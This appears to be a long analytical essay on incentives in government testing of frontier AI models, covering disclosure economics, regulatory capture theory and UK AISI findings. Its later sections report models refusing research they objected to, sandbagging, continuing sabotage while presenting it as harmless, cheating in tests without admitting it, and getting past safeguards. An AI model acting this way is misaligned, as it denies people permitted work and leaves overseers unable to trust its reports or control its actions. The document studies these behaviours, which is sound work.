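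A developer may have reason to disclose even if it will never meet the testers again. In 1981, Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) each examined a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. Buyers assume that whatever the seller leaves out is unfavourable, so the seller discloses nearly everything.

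Suppose a model's danger has four equally likely grades, from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe), and each developer wants to look as safe as possible. If no developer disclosed its results, testers would assume the average, 1.5. Developers at grades 0 and 1 would look safer by disclosing, so they do. The testers then know that a silent developer is at grade 2 or 3, and assume 2.5. The developer at grade 2 therefore discloses too, and testers can infer that any developer still silent is at grade 3. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, access agreements would hardly need a duty to report.

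Unravelling requires that disclosure costs nothing, that others can check it, and that they know the company has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the last requirement in a study of managers who keep forecasts from their shareholders. If shareholders can't tell whether a manager has any news, managers with good news disclose it, but a manager with bad news can withhold it and pass for one with none.

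In the example with four grades, suppose the testers think the developer is equally likely to have run the relevant test or not. Some silent developers then don't know their grade, so the testers' best guess of a silent developer's grade is only about 1.8. Developers at grades 2 and 3 therefore look safer if they stay silent. If the testers become 90% sure that the developer ran the test, developers at grade 2 disclose again and only those at grade 3 stay silent. Knowing which tests a company has run therefore helps testers even before they see any results, though a company that would rather not know its grade can still avoid running the test.

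Testers can also draw out information by finding problems themselves. Jung and Kwon (1988) argue in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* that managers who had kept quiet may come forward when investors learn bad news independently, to show that matters are not as bad as investors fear. A developer might similarly produce its own milder results once testers have found a danger, and the testers would then learn that the developer had withheld those results.

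Companies' written policies allow plenty of the kind of doubt Dye described. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer's promise to share "relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical capability and poses a serious unmitigated risk. This information "may include" evaluation results, so the company decides what to share. A government that receives no results under such a policy can't tell whether any exist.

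### Lighter treatment for those who report

Unravelling also fails when disclosure hurts the developer, for example when an honest report leads to a long delay. The standard remedy in law enforcement is a lower penalty for people who report their own violations, which Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose the fine is 10 and the chance of detection is one half, so an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay 5. If the authority charges slightly less than 5 for a voluntary report, offenders report, and breaking the rule still costs them about as much as before. The authority saves the expense of catching them, and they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

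In the developer's condition, gentler treatment lowers g. If officials answered a report with a quick retest rather than an open-ended delay, g might fall from 2 to 0.8. The developer would then do better to disclose even in the second row of the table, where the testers discover only one concealment in ten. But the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave American developers reason to expect harsher treatment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records participants' support for safe harbours, which protect those who report a risk from legal or reputational consequences. It warns that without such protection, companies and evaluators may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

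*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) has two further suggestions. Developers would report to government only, or even to selected parts of it, and would leave out trade secrets such as a model's architecture. This would reduce what honesty costs them in the market. They could also pay a bond in advance and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. If a developer caught hiding a finding forfeits a bond of size b, the condition becomes:

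g ≤ p(δv/(1−δ) + b)

In the third row of the table, where the relationship is unlikely to last, a bond of 2.5 restores honesty. In the second row, where discovery is unlikely, the bond would have to be 11, more than five times what the developer gains by hiding. A fairly small bond can therefore make up for a relationship that may end soon, but a bond is a poor substitute for a good chance of discovery.

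### When honesty raises later demands

Lighter treatment today may not be enough to encourage disclosure if the information leads to harsher treatment later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied firms under a central planner. A firm that produces a lot reveals that it can, and the planner then sets it a higher target. Firms foresee this and produce less than they could. This is called the ratchet effect because a ratchet turns in only one direction. The planner could avoid the problem by promising not to use what it learns, but Freixas and colleagues assumed that it can't bind itself to such a promise.

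The developer's condition can include a ratchet. Suppose that disclosing the finding leads officials to impose extra demands that cost the developer k in every later round. Honesty then pays when:

g ≤ δ(pv−k)/(1−δ)

At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, a k of 0.3 cuts the bound from 4.5 to 1.8, and the developer hides the finding. If k is larger than pv, the lasting burden of disclosing exceeds the expected loss from being caught, so the right-hand side is negative and no discount factor can make disclosure worthwhile. A longer future then makes disclosure even less attractive, because the developer would have to meet the extra demands for longer.

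*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) reaches a similar result for test scores. An AI agent whose ability only it knows chooses how well to perform in an evaluation. If good performance makes later deployment less likely, the agent sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging increases with the discount factor, the value of future deployment and the weight that decision-makers give to the result. Better measurement alone doesn't cause sandbagging, because the agent performs as well as it can when the result has no later consequences.

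Developers may face a ratchet effect under Executive Order 14409, because a high score on the classified benchmarks can bring a model under government review. The government can hardly promise to ignore the scores, since it runs the benchmarks to act on them.

### Game models of AI regulation

Recent models of AI regulation mostly use evolutionary game theory. In these models, companies and users copy whichever behaviour earns more, and researchers work out which behaviours survive. The field is still young, and the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) found few attempts to estimate the near-term or long-term effects of proposed regulation.

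Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modelled repeated dealings between users and AI companies in *Trust or Check?*. Companies sell either safe products, which cost more to make, or unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty. If users never check, selling unsafe products is more profitable unless the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. If users check every time and leave after the first bad experience, an unsafe company profits in only one round. But checking costs money, so users are tempted to stop once things go well. In the long run, the populations settled into one of three states, in which users avoided unsafe products, widely adopted them, or widely adopted safe ones. Widespread adoption of safe products required penalties above the extra cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally.

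In one strategy in this model, the user checks every time until the company has been safe for a set number of rounds, then checks only occasionally, like a tester with a trusted partner. But each company is either always safe or always unsafe, so none can behave well until the user relaxes and then cut corners, as the firms that fooled the American safety inspectors did. The result may therefore make relaxed checking look safer than it would be with a developer that plans ahead. The model also represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty.

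In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked whether press reports could get companies to develop AI safely without government involvement. Users can pay to follow a careful news outlet or follow a careless one that is right half the time. Let a be the chance that the careful outlet judges a company correctly, and b what a company earns from each user. If every user follows the careful outlet, safety pays when its extra cost is less than (2a−1)b. With a = 0.75, that limit is half of b. With a = 0.5, the reports are no better than a coin toss, and safety never pays. Cooperation also collapsed when good reporting became too expensive. These findings concern public disclosure, since the only punishment is that users stop buying.

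*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models regulators, like companies and users, as a population, and they may stop regulating if it doesn't benefit them. When rewards and fines were small, all 64 starting points led to no cooperation. Companies provided accurate information, users adopted it and governments kept regulating only when rewards and fines were suitably balanced. *Both eyes open* (2023) varies what private regulators earn for catching unsafe firms, which is more relevant to the testers' incentives than to the developer's.

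In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which language models play developers, funders and a regulator. The regulator reacts to published scores, incidents and news coverage and cannot observe a developer's abilities directly, so the simulation does not include private disclosure. Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

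All these results depend on assumptions about what people can find out. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a model of oversight in which customers depend on one AI supplier, treats the supplier's risk as common knowledge and leaves private information to later work, so it cannot settle whether a developer will reveal a danger that only the developer knows about. The paper does suggest comparing the incidents in a company's internal records with the reports it files with regulators. Over enough rounds, this would show how often companies withhold bad news, but it requires a kind of access to company documents that the public American terms do not mention.

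## How can repeated dealing lead to capture?

Suppose the government testers, rather than the developer's own staff, discover that a new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computers. They tell the developer privately and then have to decide whether to tell the public. The developer may respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model from them, so the testers also have to weigh the benefit of telling the public now against the possible loss of access to later models.

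### The tester's condition

The tester gains b by publishing an adverse finding, through public trust, professional credit and the satisfaction of having warned people. Access to the developer's models is worth a to the tester in each round. If the tester publishes, the developer cuts off access for good with probability q. (In the developer's condition, q stood for the chance of false suspicion. From here on it means the risk of losing access.) Future access is worth δa/(1−δ), by the same sum as before, so the tester publishes only if:

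b ≥ qδa/(1−δ)

The table gives the smallest b at which the tester publishes when a = 1. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Discount factor δ | Risk of losing access q | Smallest b at which the tester publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Any | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.3, a tester that gains 2 from a finding keeps it private if δ is 0.9 but publishes it if δ is 0.6.

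Milder retaliation gives the tester much less reason to stay silent. If the developer withheld only its next model, the threshold in the first row would fall from 2.7 to 0.27. But if the developer withdrew for good and four others took the report as a warning and did the same, the tester would lose five times as much, and the threshold would rise to 13.5.

### Why patience makes testers timid

The term δ/(1−δ) appears in both the developer's condition and the tester's. It rises from 1.5 at δ = 0.6 to 9 at δ = 0.9, which makes hiding a finding more costly for the developer and publishing one more costly for the tester. If both sides have the same discount factor, the developer discloses and the tester publishes only when:

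g/(pv) ≤ δ/(1−δ) ≤ b/(qa)

The developer in the earlier example, with g = 2, p = 0.5 and v = 1, discloses only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.8. A tester with b = 1, q = 0.3 and a = 1 publishes only if δ is at most 0.77, so no value of δ leads to both disclosure and publication. If b is 2, the tester publishes up to a δ of 0.87, so both happen only in the narrow range from 0.8 to 0.87.

Making the relationship less secure would embolden the tester, but it would also tempt the developer to hide things. Reducing q avoids this drawback because q does not appear in the developer's condition. When q is zero, for example because a law guarantees access, the upper limit and the conflict both disappear, so the relationship can last for any length of time without making the tester timid.

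In practice, the two sides may not be equally patient. A developer that expects to release models for decades could face officials who expect to leave within two years. This combination would be good unless the officials hope the developer will hire them.

A tester that keeps quiet to protect its access may also be acting in the public interest. The developer still receives the finding and can repair the model, and one blunt report might deprive the public of early warning about the next ten models. But b measures the tester's own gain, which may be much smaller than the public's. A hospital that could have strengthened its defences if it had known of the finding gains nothing from the tester's good relations with the developer.

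### Hiding evidence from the government

Testing bodies work for governments, which rely on them to pass on what they learn. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper published as an article in 1991, models a similar arrangement between a firm, the agency that regulates it, and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low. Congress would pay the firm less if it knew the costs were low, but it relies on the agency to find out. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs. It can show Congress the proof or pretend it found nothing, but it can't invent evidence, so it can help a low-cost firm only by hiding the proof.

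Firms can reward an agency's silence with bribes, but Laffont and Tirole thought these uncommon and put more weight on future jobs, personal friendships and help from friendly politicians. A firm can also spare the agency public criticism. These favours are usually worth less to the agency than they cost the firm. If each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm two dollars, a firm with $10 million at stake can offer favours worth at most $5 million to the agency. Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for producing evidence, and it can change the regulation so that the firm has less at stake. Laffont and Tirole found that an industry has more power over its regulator when it benefits from a wider gap between what it knows and what Congress knows.

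Much of this applies to AI testing. A tester may have solid evidence, such as a record of the model completing an attack, and still call the result inconclusive, and few ministers could tell that this was wrong. Developers can also offer access as a favour. They give up less this way than by paying a bribe, because access is legal, the testers need it to do their jobs, and the developer gets free testing in return.

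But the agency in the model can investigate without the firm's permission, and its chance of finding proof depends on its budget. An AI developer can lower its testers' chance of finding proof by giving them an AI system late or in a restricted form. If they find nothing, the developer doesn't need their silence. The most compliant testers may therefore be those working with developers that give generous access, while more independent testers may see too little to have anything to suppress.

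### Collusion that grows with time

A firm can't sue an agency for breaking a promise to hide evidence, but economists often assumed that such bargains would hold. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, instead derived capture from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency, to explain why regulation becomes less efficient as an agency ages. The extent of capture depends on how much the politicians, the regulator and the firm each value the future, and on what they know. Corrupt and honest understandings are therefore both relational contracts, and patience can sustain either kind.

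The idea that repeated dealing leads to capture is much older than the mathematical models of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while gradually adopting the railroads' point of view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

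De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain how a firm can buy leniency without making an explicit deal. In each round, the firm wants approval for a new product, and a government expert looks for evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose the product earns the firm 10 and has a one-in-five chance of causing damage of 30. The average damage is 6, less than the 10 the firm earns, so a policymaker without evidence should approve the product. An expert who finds evidence of danger and hides it therefore gets a dangerous product approved.

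The firm would like to reward a lenient expert with a job. The expert has no guarantee that it will, but can see whether it hired earlier experts who were lenient. The firm can't build this kind of reputation with bribes, because bribes have to stay secret. The promise of a job is credible only if the firm cares about the future and keeps dealing with the regulator. Otherwise it has no reason to keep its word, and the expert knows this.

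Some evidence supports this mechanism. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. But Kempf found in 2020 that the more accurate analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's were more likely to get jobs with the banks whose securities they rated. Officials who want to be hired may therefore try to look competent as well as friendly.

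In AI testing, too, a model is more likely to be released if the testing body stays silent. Developers could also build a reputation through how they grant access. If a company regularly gave models early to a testing institute that was gentle in its criticism and late to one that was blunt, other institutes would infer that blunt criticism delays access, even if the company never threatened them.

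Testing bodies are only three years old, so it is debatable whether they have existed long enough for a life cycle. But if the number of rounds matters more than the number of years, their relationships with developers may move through the cycle much faster than a railroad commission's relationships with railroads. Political upheaval may slow the process in the American case. It is unclear from the theory which effect should be larger.

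### When cooperation shades into capture

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) starts from a study by Grabosky and Braithwaite of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Agencies relied less on prosecution when they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Under these conditions, one would expect both cooperation through tit-for-tat and capture, and the study could not distinguish between them.

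AI testing meets at least the first two conditions. Agencies usually guard against capture by reducing familiarity, whether they rotate inspectors, oversee several industries, or leave officials little discretion. An AI testing body that frequently rotated its staff would lose much of what they had learned from a company's earlier models.

Some sympathy for industry can improve regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite show this by extending Scholz's game, in which an agency chooses between flexible and strict enforcement. In their version, the agency weights the firm's payoff by α and its own by 1−α. The payoffs below are illustrative.

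| Firm | Agency | Firm's payoff | Agency's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Flexible | 4 | 4 |
| Evades | Flexible | 5 | 0 |
| Evades | Strict | 3 | 3 |
| Complies | Strict | 0 | 5 |

In a single meeting with a compliant firm, an agency with no sympathy for the firm is strict, because it gets a payoff of 5 from being strict and only 4 from being flexible. If α, the weight the agency puts on the firm's profits, is above 0.2, it prefers to be flexible with a compliant firm. If α is above 0.6, it is flexible even with a firm that evades. Between those values, it is flexible with compliant firms but still punishes evasion, which is what the public should want.

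Ayres and Braithwaite call the move from conflict to cooperation "efficient capture", which benefits everyone. They distinguish it from two harmful forms. In "inefficient capture", a firm that had been cooperating with the agency starts to evade, and the agency lets it. Their combined payoff falls from 8 to 5. In "zero-sum capture", the agency stops fighting a firm that was already evading. The firm gains 2 and the agency loses 3, so despite the name, their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.

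The thresholds depend on how much the agency can achieve by being strict. If conflict left each side with only 0.5, the agency would tolerate evasion at any α above 0.1, which is far less sympathy than it would need to treat honest firms fairly. AI testers have weak sanctions and may be in roughly this position, so even a little sympathy could lead them to tolerate evasion.

The proposed remedy is to bring in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would receive all the regulator's information, take part in negotiations and have the same right to sue as the regulator. A firm that wanted lenient treatment would have to win over both. If nine groups had these rights and each cost as much to win over as the agency, harmful capture would be ten times as expensive. Some activists would refuse any offer. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the proposal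 underestimates how subtly interest groups exert influence, and doubts that adopting it would make regulation serve the public better.

Secrecy makes this remedy harder to apply to AI, because no government will give a campaign group detailed results on how a model helps with biological weapons. But a second public body with security clearance could see them. The first tester would then gain little by suppressing a finding, since the second body might reveal it and make the first look bad.

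### Capture through shared outlook

Officials can also be captured by sincerely coming to share an industry's beliefs, rather than by knowingly trading silence for access. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. Before the 2008 crisis, American bank regulators loosened many rules in ways that banks wanted, and many of them thought that freer markets would benefit the public. Kwak attributes cultural capture to regulators being more easily persuaded by people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle.

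The evidence for these influences comes mainly from psychology and economics experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others. In another experiment, researchers chose "stars" more or less at random but attributed the choice to trivia quiz scores. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff from a new consumer protection bureau to a large bank. An employee of the bank's regulator was there too, and when a bank executive mistook this person for a member of the bureau, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you."

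Laboratory games differ from regulatory decisions, and Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Kwak (2016) repeats the point in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because any regulatory decision has several possible causes. The theory also allows for resistance to capture. People who join an environmental agency usually want to protect the environment, which may help them resist industry. People who join a testing body out of concern about dangerous AI may be similarly hard to win over.

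Government testers and company researchers share much of their thinking. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined academics in writing *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper defined "frontier AI" models by their potential for severe harm to public safety and recommended outside scrutiny and risk assessments before release. Governments later built their testing around much the same ideas. But the paper also said that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed licences and enforcement powers, which one would hardly expect from companies trying to avoid rules. A suspicious reader could reply that licences keep out new competitors. The shared vocabulary is consistent with both readings and with simple agreement about the risks.

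Guaranteed access would not prevent cultural capture, if such capture occurs. Setting q to zero helps testers who are afraid to publish a finding, but not those who have come to share the developer's view that the finding is unimportant.

### Favourable treatment without capture

Close relationships may also be good for the public. Reiss (2012) argues that scholars should study empirically when this is so, instead of calling agencies captured. The best theoretical reason for caution comes from *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004), which asks whether large firms might get favourable treatment from a regulator they have not captured. The regulator in the model must decide when it knows enough about a product to approve it. Waiting brings more information but delays a product that may be useful, and political pressure for a decision varies. The model's main application is to new drugs.

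A regulator that learns from a firm's record can appear to favour that firm. Suppose a regulator approves a product once the odds that it is safe reach 19 to 1, and each successful test doubles the odds. A newcomer that starts at even odds needs five tests, while a firm whose good record starts it at 4 to 1 needs three. The regulator applies the same standard to both, but the familiar firm is approved sooner. An outsider who compared only the waiting times might well conclude that the firm had captured the regulator.

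This is a strong objection to inferring capture from gentle treatment. If UK AISI spent less time on a developer it knew well, it might simply need less time. A better check is how safe the products turn out to be. Products from familiar firms should be about as safe as others if the regulator has only learned, but less safe if it has lowered its standard, just as the patents turned out worse in the study by Tabakovic and Wollmann. For AI models, this could mean comparing the dangers found after release with those the testers had reported before it.

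However, learning justifies less in AI testing than in drug approval because test results go out of date quickly. A developer's good record is some evidence of its honesty and competence, but much weaker evidence of what its latest model can do. A tester would therefore be wrong to shorten its tests of dangerous abilities mainly because earlier models had passed.

### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. Every regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners always succeeds. Their definition of capture requires that the shift be consistent or repeated and that it come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should:

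- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry acted intentionally to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until it was abolished. Even there, they find proof of the industry's intent and action hard to establish.

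For a testing body, the account of the public interest might be that testers should make any serious danger public once doing so would no longer help attackers. The shift could show up as a pattern of published reports milder than the testers' own internal results. Proving intent would require something like a message in which a developer linked future access to gentler wording. A late delivery after a harsh report would suggest intent, but an ordinary engineering problem might have caused it.

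Under the tester's condition, testers who believe that q is 0.3 stay silent whether or not any developer has threatened them. If the testers only imagined the threat, Carpenter and Moss would not call the result capture, though the public loses the same information. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases because they think false accusations are the more common mistake. That is reasonable for scholars with access to archives, but in AI testing the agreements and most of the results are confidential, so a lack of proof is only weak evidence for or against capture.

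They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. A timid tester that gets flaws repaired in private would be weakly captured at worst. The capture would become strong if legislators decided they didn't need to pass a law because the tester existed, while its reports left out the dangers that would have changed their minds. Olney hoped for something similar from the railroad commission.

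Economists once worried mainly about firms that used regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the more obvious danger for AI testing, because the testers have few powers that a company could use against its rivals.

### Capture by industry and control by politicians

Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress wanted what was best for society, and admitted that this was a simplification. Real politicians may want a testing body to keep quiet, for example to protect a trade deal or avoid embarrassment. They also have stronger means of influencing it than any developer, because Congress can cut an agency's budget, change its responsibilities, investigate it in public or abolish it.

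The tester's condition can include this pressure. Let r be the chance that politicians punish the tester for publishing, and c what the punishment costs it in each later round. If the two losses simply add up, the tester publishes only if:

b ≥ δ(qa+rc)/(1−δ)

Suppose a law guarantees access, so q is zero, but r is 0.1 and c is 3. At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 2.7, the same as in the first example, so the tester is as timid as before even though the developer no longer has leverage over it.

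Industry capture and political control can look alike in a single case but should differ over time. A tester captured by industry would be lenient with developers whichever party governed, while one under political control would treat them differently when the government or its priorities changed. A politically controlled tester could be too harsh as well as too lenient. It might publicise the faults of foreign models, or those of a company that had fallen out with the government. Politicians can also interfere with access directly, as the White House did with its short-lived request to withhold models from UK AISI.

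Elected governments may set their agencies' priorities, so Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation that starts within an agency. But firms also lobby politicians, and Laffont and Tirole counted elected officials among the main channels for influencing a regulator. A minister who weakens a testing body out of conviction has made a political choice that voters can reverse. The same decision would count as capture if developers had persuaded the minister to make it against the public interest. Evidence of that would be in the minister's correspondence rather than in the testers' reports.

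## What has government testing brought to light?

UK AISI has published several findings that embarrass developers, most of them in 2026 and about models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such findings would be few if fear of losing access kept government testers quiet. The table lists the best-documented rounds of testing by date of publication, including some conducted after release. A dash means the developer is not known to have publicly linked a change to the result.

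| Models | Testers | Date | Access | Main finding | Published by | Developer's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US | Nov 2024 | Before release | Testers usually got past the built-in safeguards | Testers | – |
| OpenAI o1 | UK and US | Dec 2024 | Before release | Solved 45% of a set of hacking exercises | Testers | – |
| ChatGPT Agent | US | Sept 2025 | Before and after release | Two security flaws | OpenAI | Repaired within one business day |
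| Claude Opus 4.5 and three others | UK | Nov 2025 | Full reasoning for Anthropic's models only | No sabotage; frequent refusals by two models | Testers | Refusals near zero in later models, for reasons not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK | Apr 2026 | Early version | Took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts | Testers | Anthropic had already limited the release |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and two others | UK | Apr 2026 | Pre-release versions of the first two | No unprompted sabotage; Mythos Preview continued another model's in 7% of cases | Testers | – |
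| Five OpenAI and Anthropic models | UK | July 2026 | Full reasoning for three | All tried to cheat | Testers | – |
| Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five unnamed models | UK | Aug 2026 | Internet on, misuse filters off | 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets | Testers, later Anthropic too | Anthropic paused some outside tests and tightened controls |
| Mythos 5.2 and others | UK | Dec 2026 | Mythos 5.2 before release, safeguards off | Models are becoming harder to monitor | Testers | – |

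The last column is mostly empty, because outsiders can learn about findings much more easily than about repairs.

### Early tests and quick repairs

The British and American institutes published their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of o1 on 18 December. In most of their attempts, the testers got Claude to give answers that its built-in safeguards should have blocked. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Both reports came out after the models did, so the public could use each model before seeing the results of its pre-release test.

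The best evidence that developers fixed what government testers found dates from September 2025. OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Combined with a third technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had also received more than a dozen reports from UK AISI about weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic said that one of the testers' discoveries had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single flaw. UK AISI published its own account of the two collaborations on 13 September.

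These repairs are good evidence that private feedback works, but weaker evidence that companies are willing to publish bad news. A company loses little by describing a flaw it has already fixed, and doing so makes it look responsible. A flaw that took six months to repair, or that the company decided not to fix, would be a harder test of that willingness.

Finding a general way round a model's safety rules took minutes for one model and several hours for another released six months later, a fortyfold improvement in safeguards, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The testers' feedback probably contributed to this improvement, but companies were also working on the problem themselves, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

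### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

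Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack takes many steps. The testers therefore also used simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to full control of it, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were still rising when the attempts reached their computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power could expect better results.

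Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. The successes also have limits, because neither range had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and drew no conclusion about well-defended ones.

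A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the results, notes a substantial gap between the early version the institute first reviewed and the final one. Officials who relied on the April test would have believed that the model could not complete the industrial range, and would have been wrong within weeks. Without hiding anything, a developer can lead testers to underestimate a model by giving them an early version.

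By February 2026, the testers had also shortened their estimated doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year instead of about 2.8-fold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend.

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview on its own initiative, and critics suspected a marketing ploy or a shortage of computing capacity. The Decoder judged that the British results at least partly supported the company's decision. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking can therefore help the developer, because it also confirms that the product is very capable. Findings that a model cheats or deceives people have no such commercial benefit, so they are a better test of the testers' independence.

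### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do safety research. A model that quietly did this work badly could make later models less safe, and the damage might be hard to notice. UK AISI has tested for this in simulations, where a second AI model writes the user's messages and simulates the computer's responses.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round of testing on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research they objected to, such as work on making models less autonomous. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases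 and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The researchers warn that their tests might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of not getting caught.

The institute expanded the study to 297 scenarios in April 2026 and included pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that no model began sabotage unprompted and that the two newest models almost never refused to help. In a new test, the institute gave each model a half-finished job in which another model had already started to sabotage the research, and checked whether it corrected the problem or continued the sabotage.

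| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases while contradicting this in its private reasoning. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. The testers did not know why. This test provides less direct evidence than the unprompted one because a model might never inherit sabotaged work in practice, though it could in a company where several models share tasks.

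The 65% figure came from a continuing collaboration with Anthropic, and a tester who wanted to please the company could easily have left it out. Producing the figure also required the full text of the model's reasoning, so that testers could compare it with the model's answers to the user. Souly and colleagues had that text for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. A company that shows testers more gives them more to criticise, so a reader who only counts unflattering findings may mistake the more open company for the more dangerous one.

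### Cheating in tests

In July 2026 the institute reported on models that cheat in its hacking exercises. A model cheats when it pursues its goal through actions the exercise forbids, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that runs the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives each model's cheating rate over 475 runs.

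| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures because the automated monitor that read the record of every run could miss some cases, as checks against hand-picked examples had shown the testers. More capable models did not cheat more, which suggested to the testers that training methods matter more than ability. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

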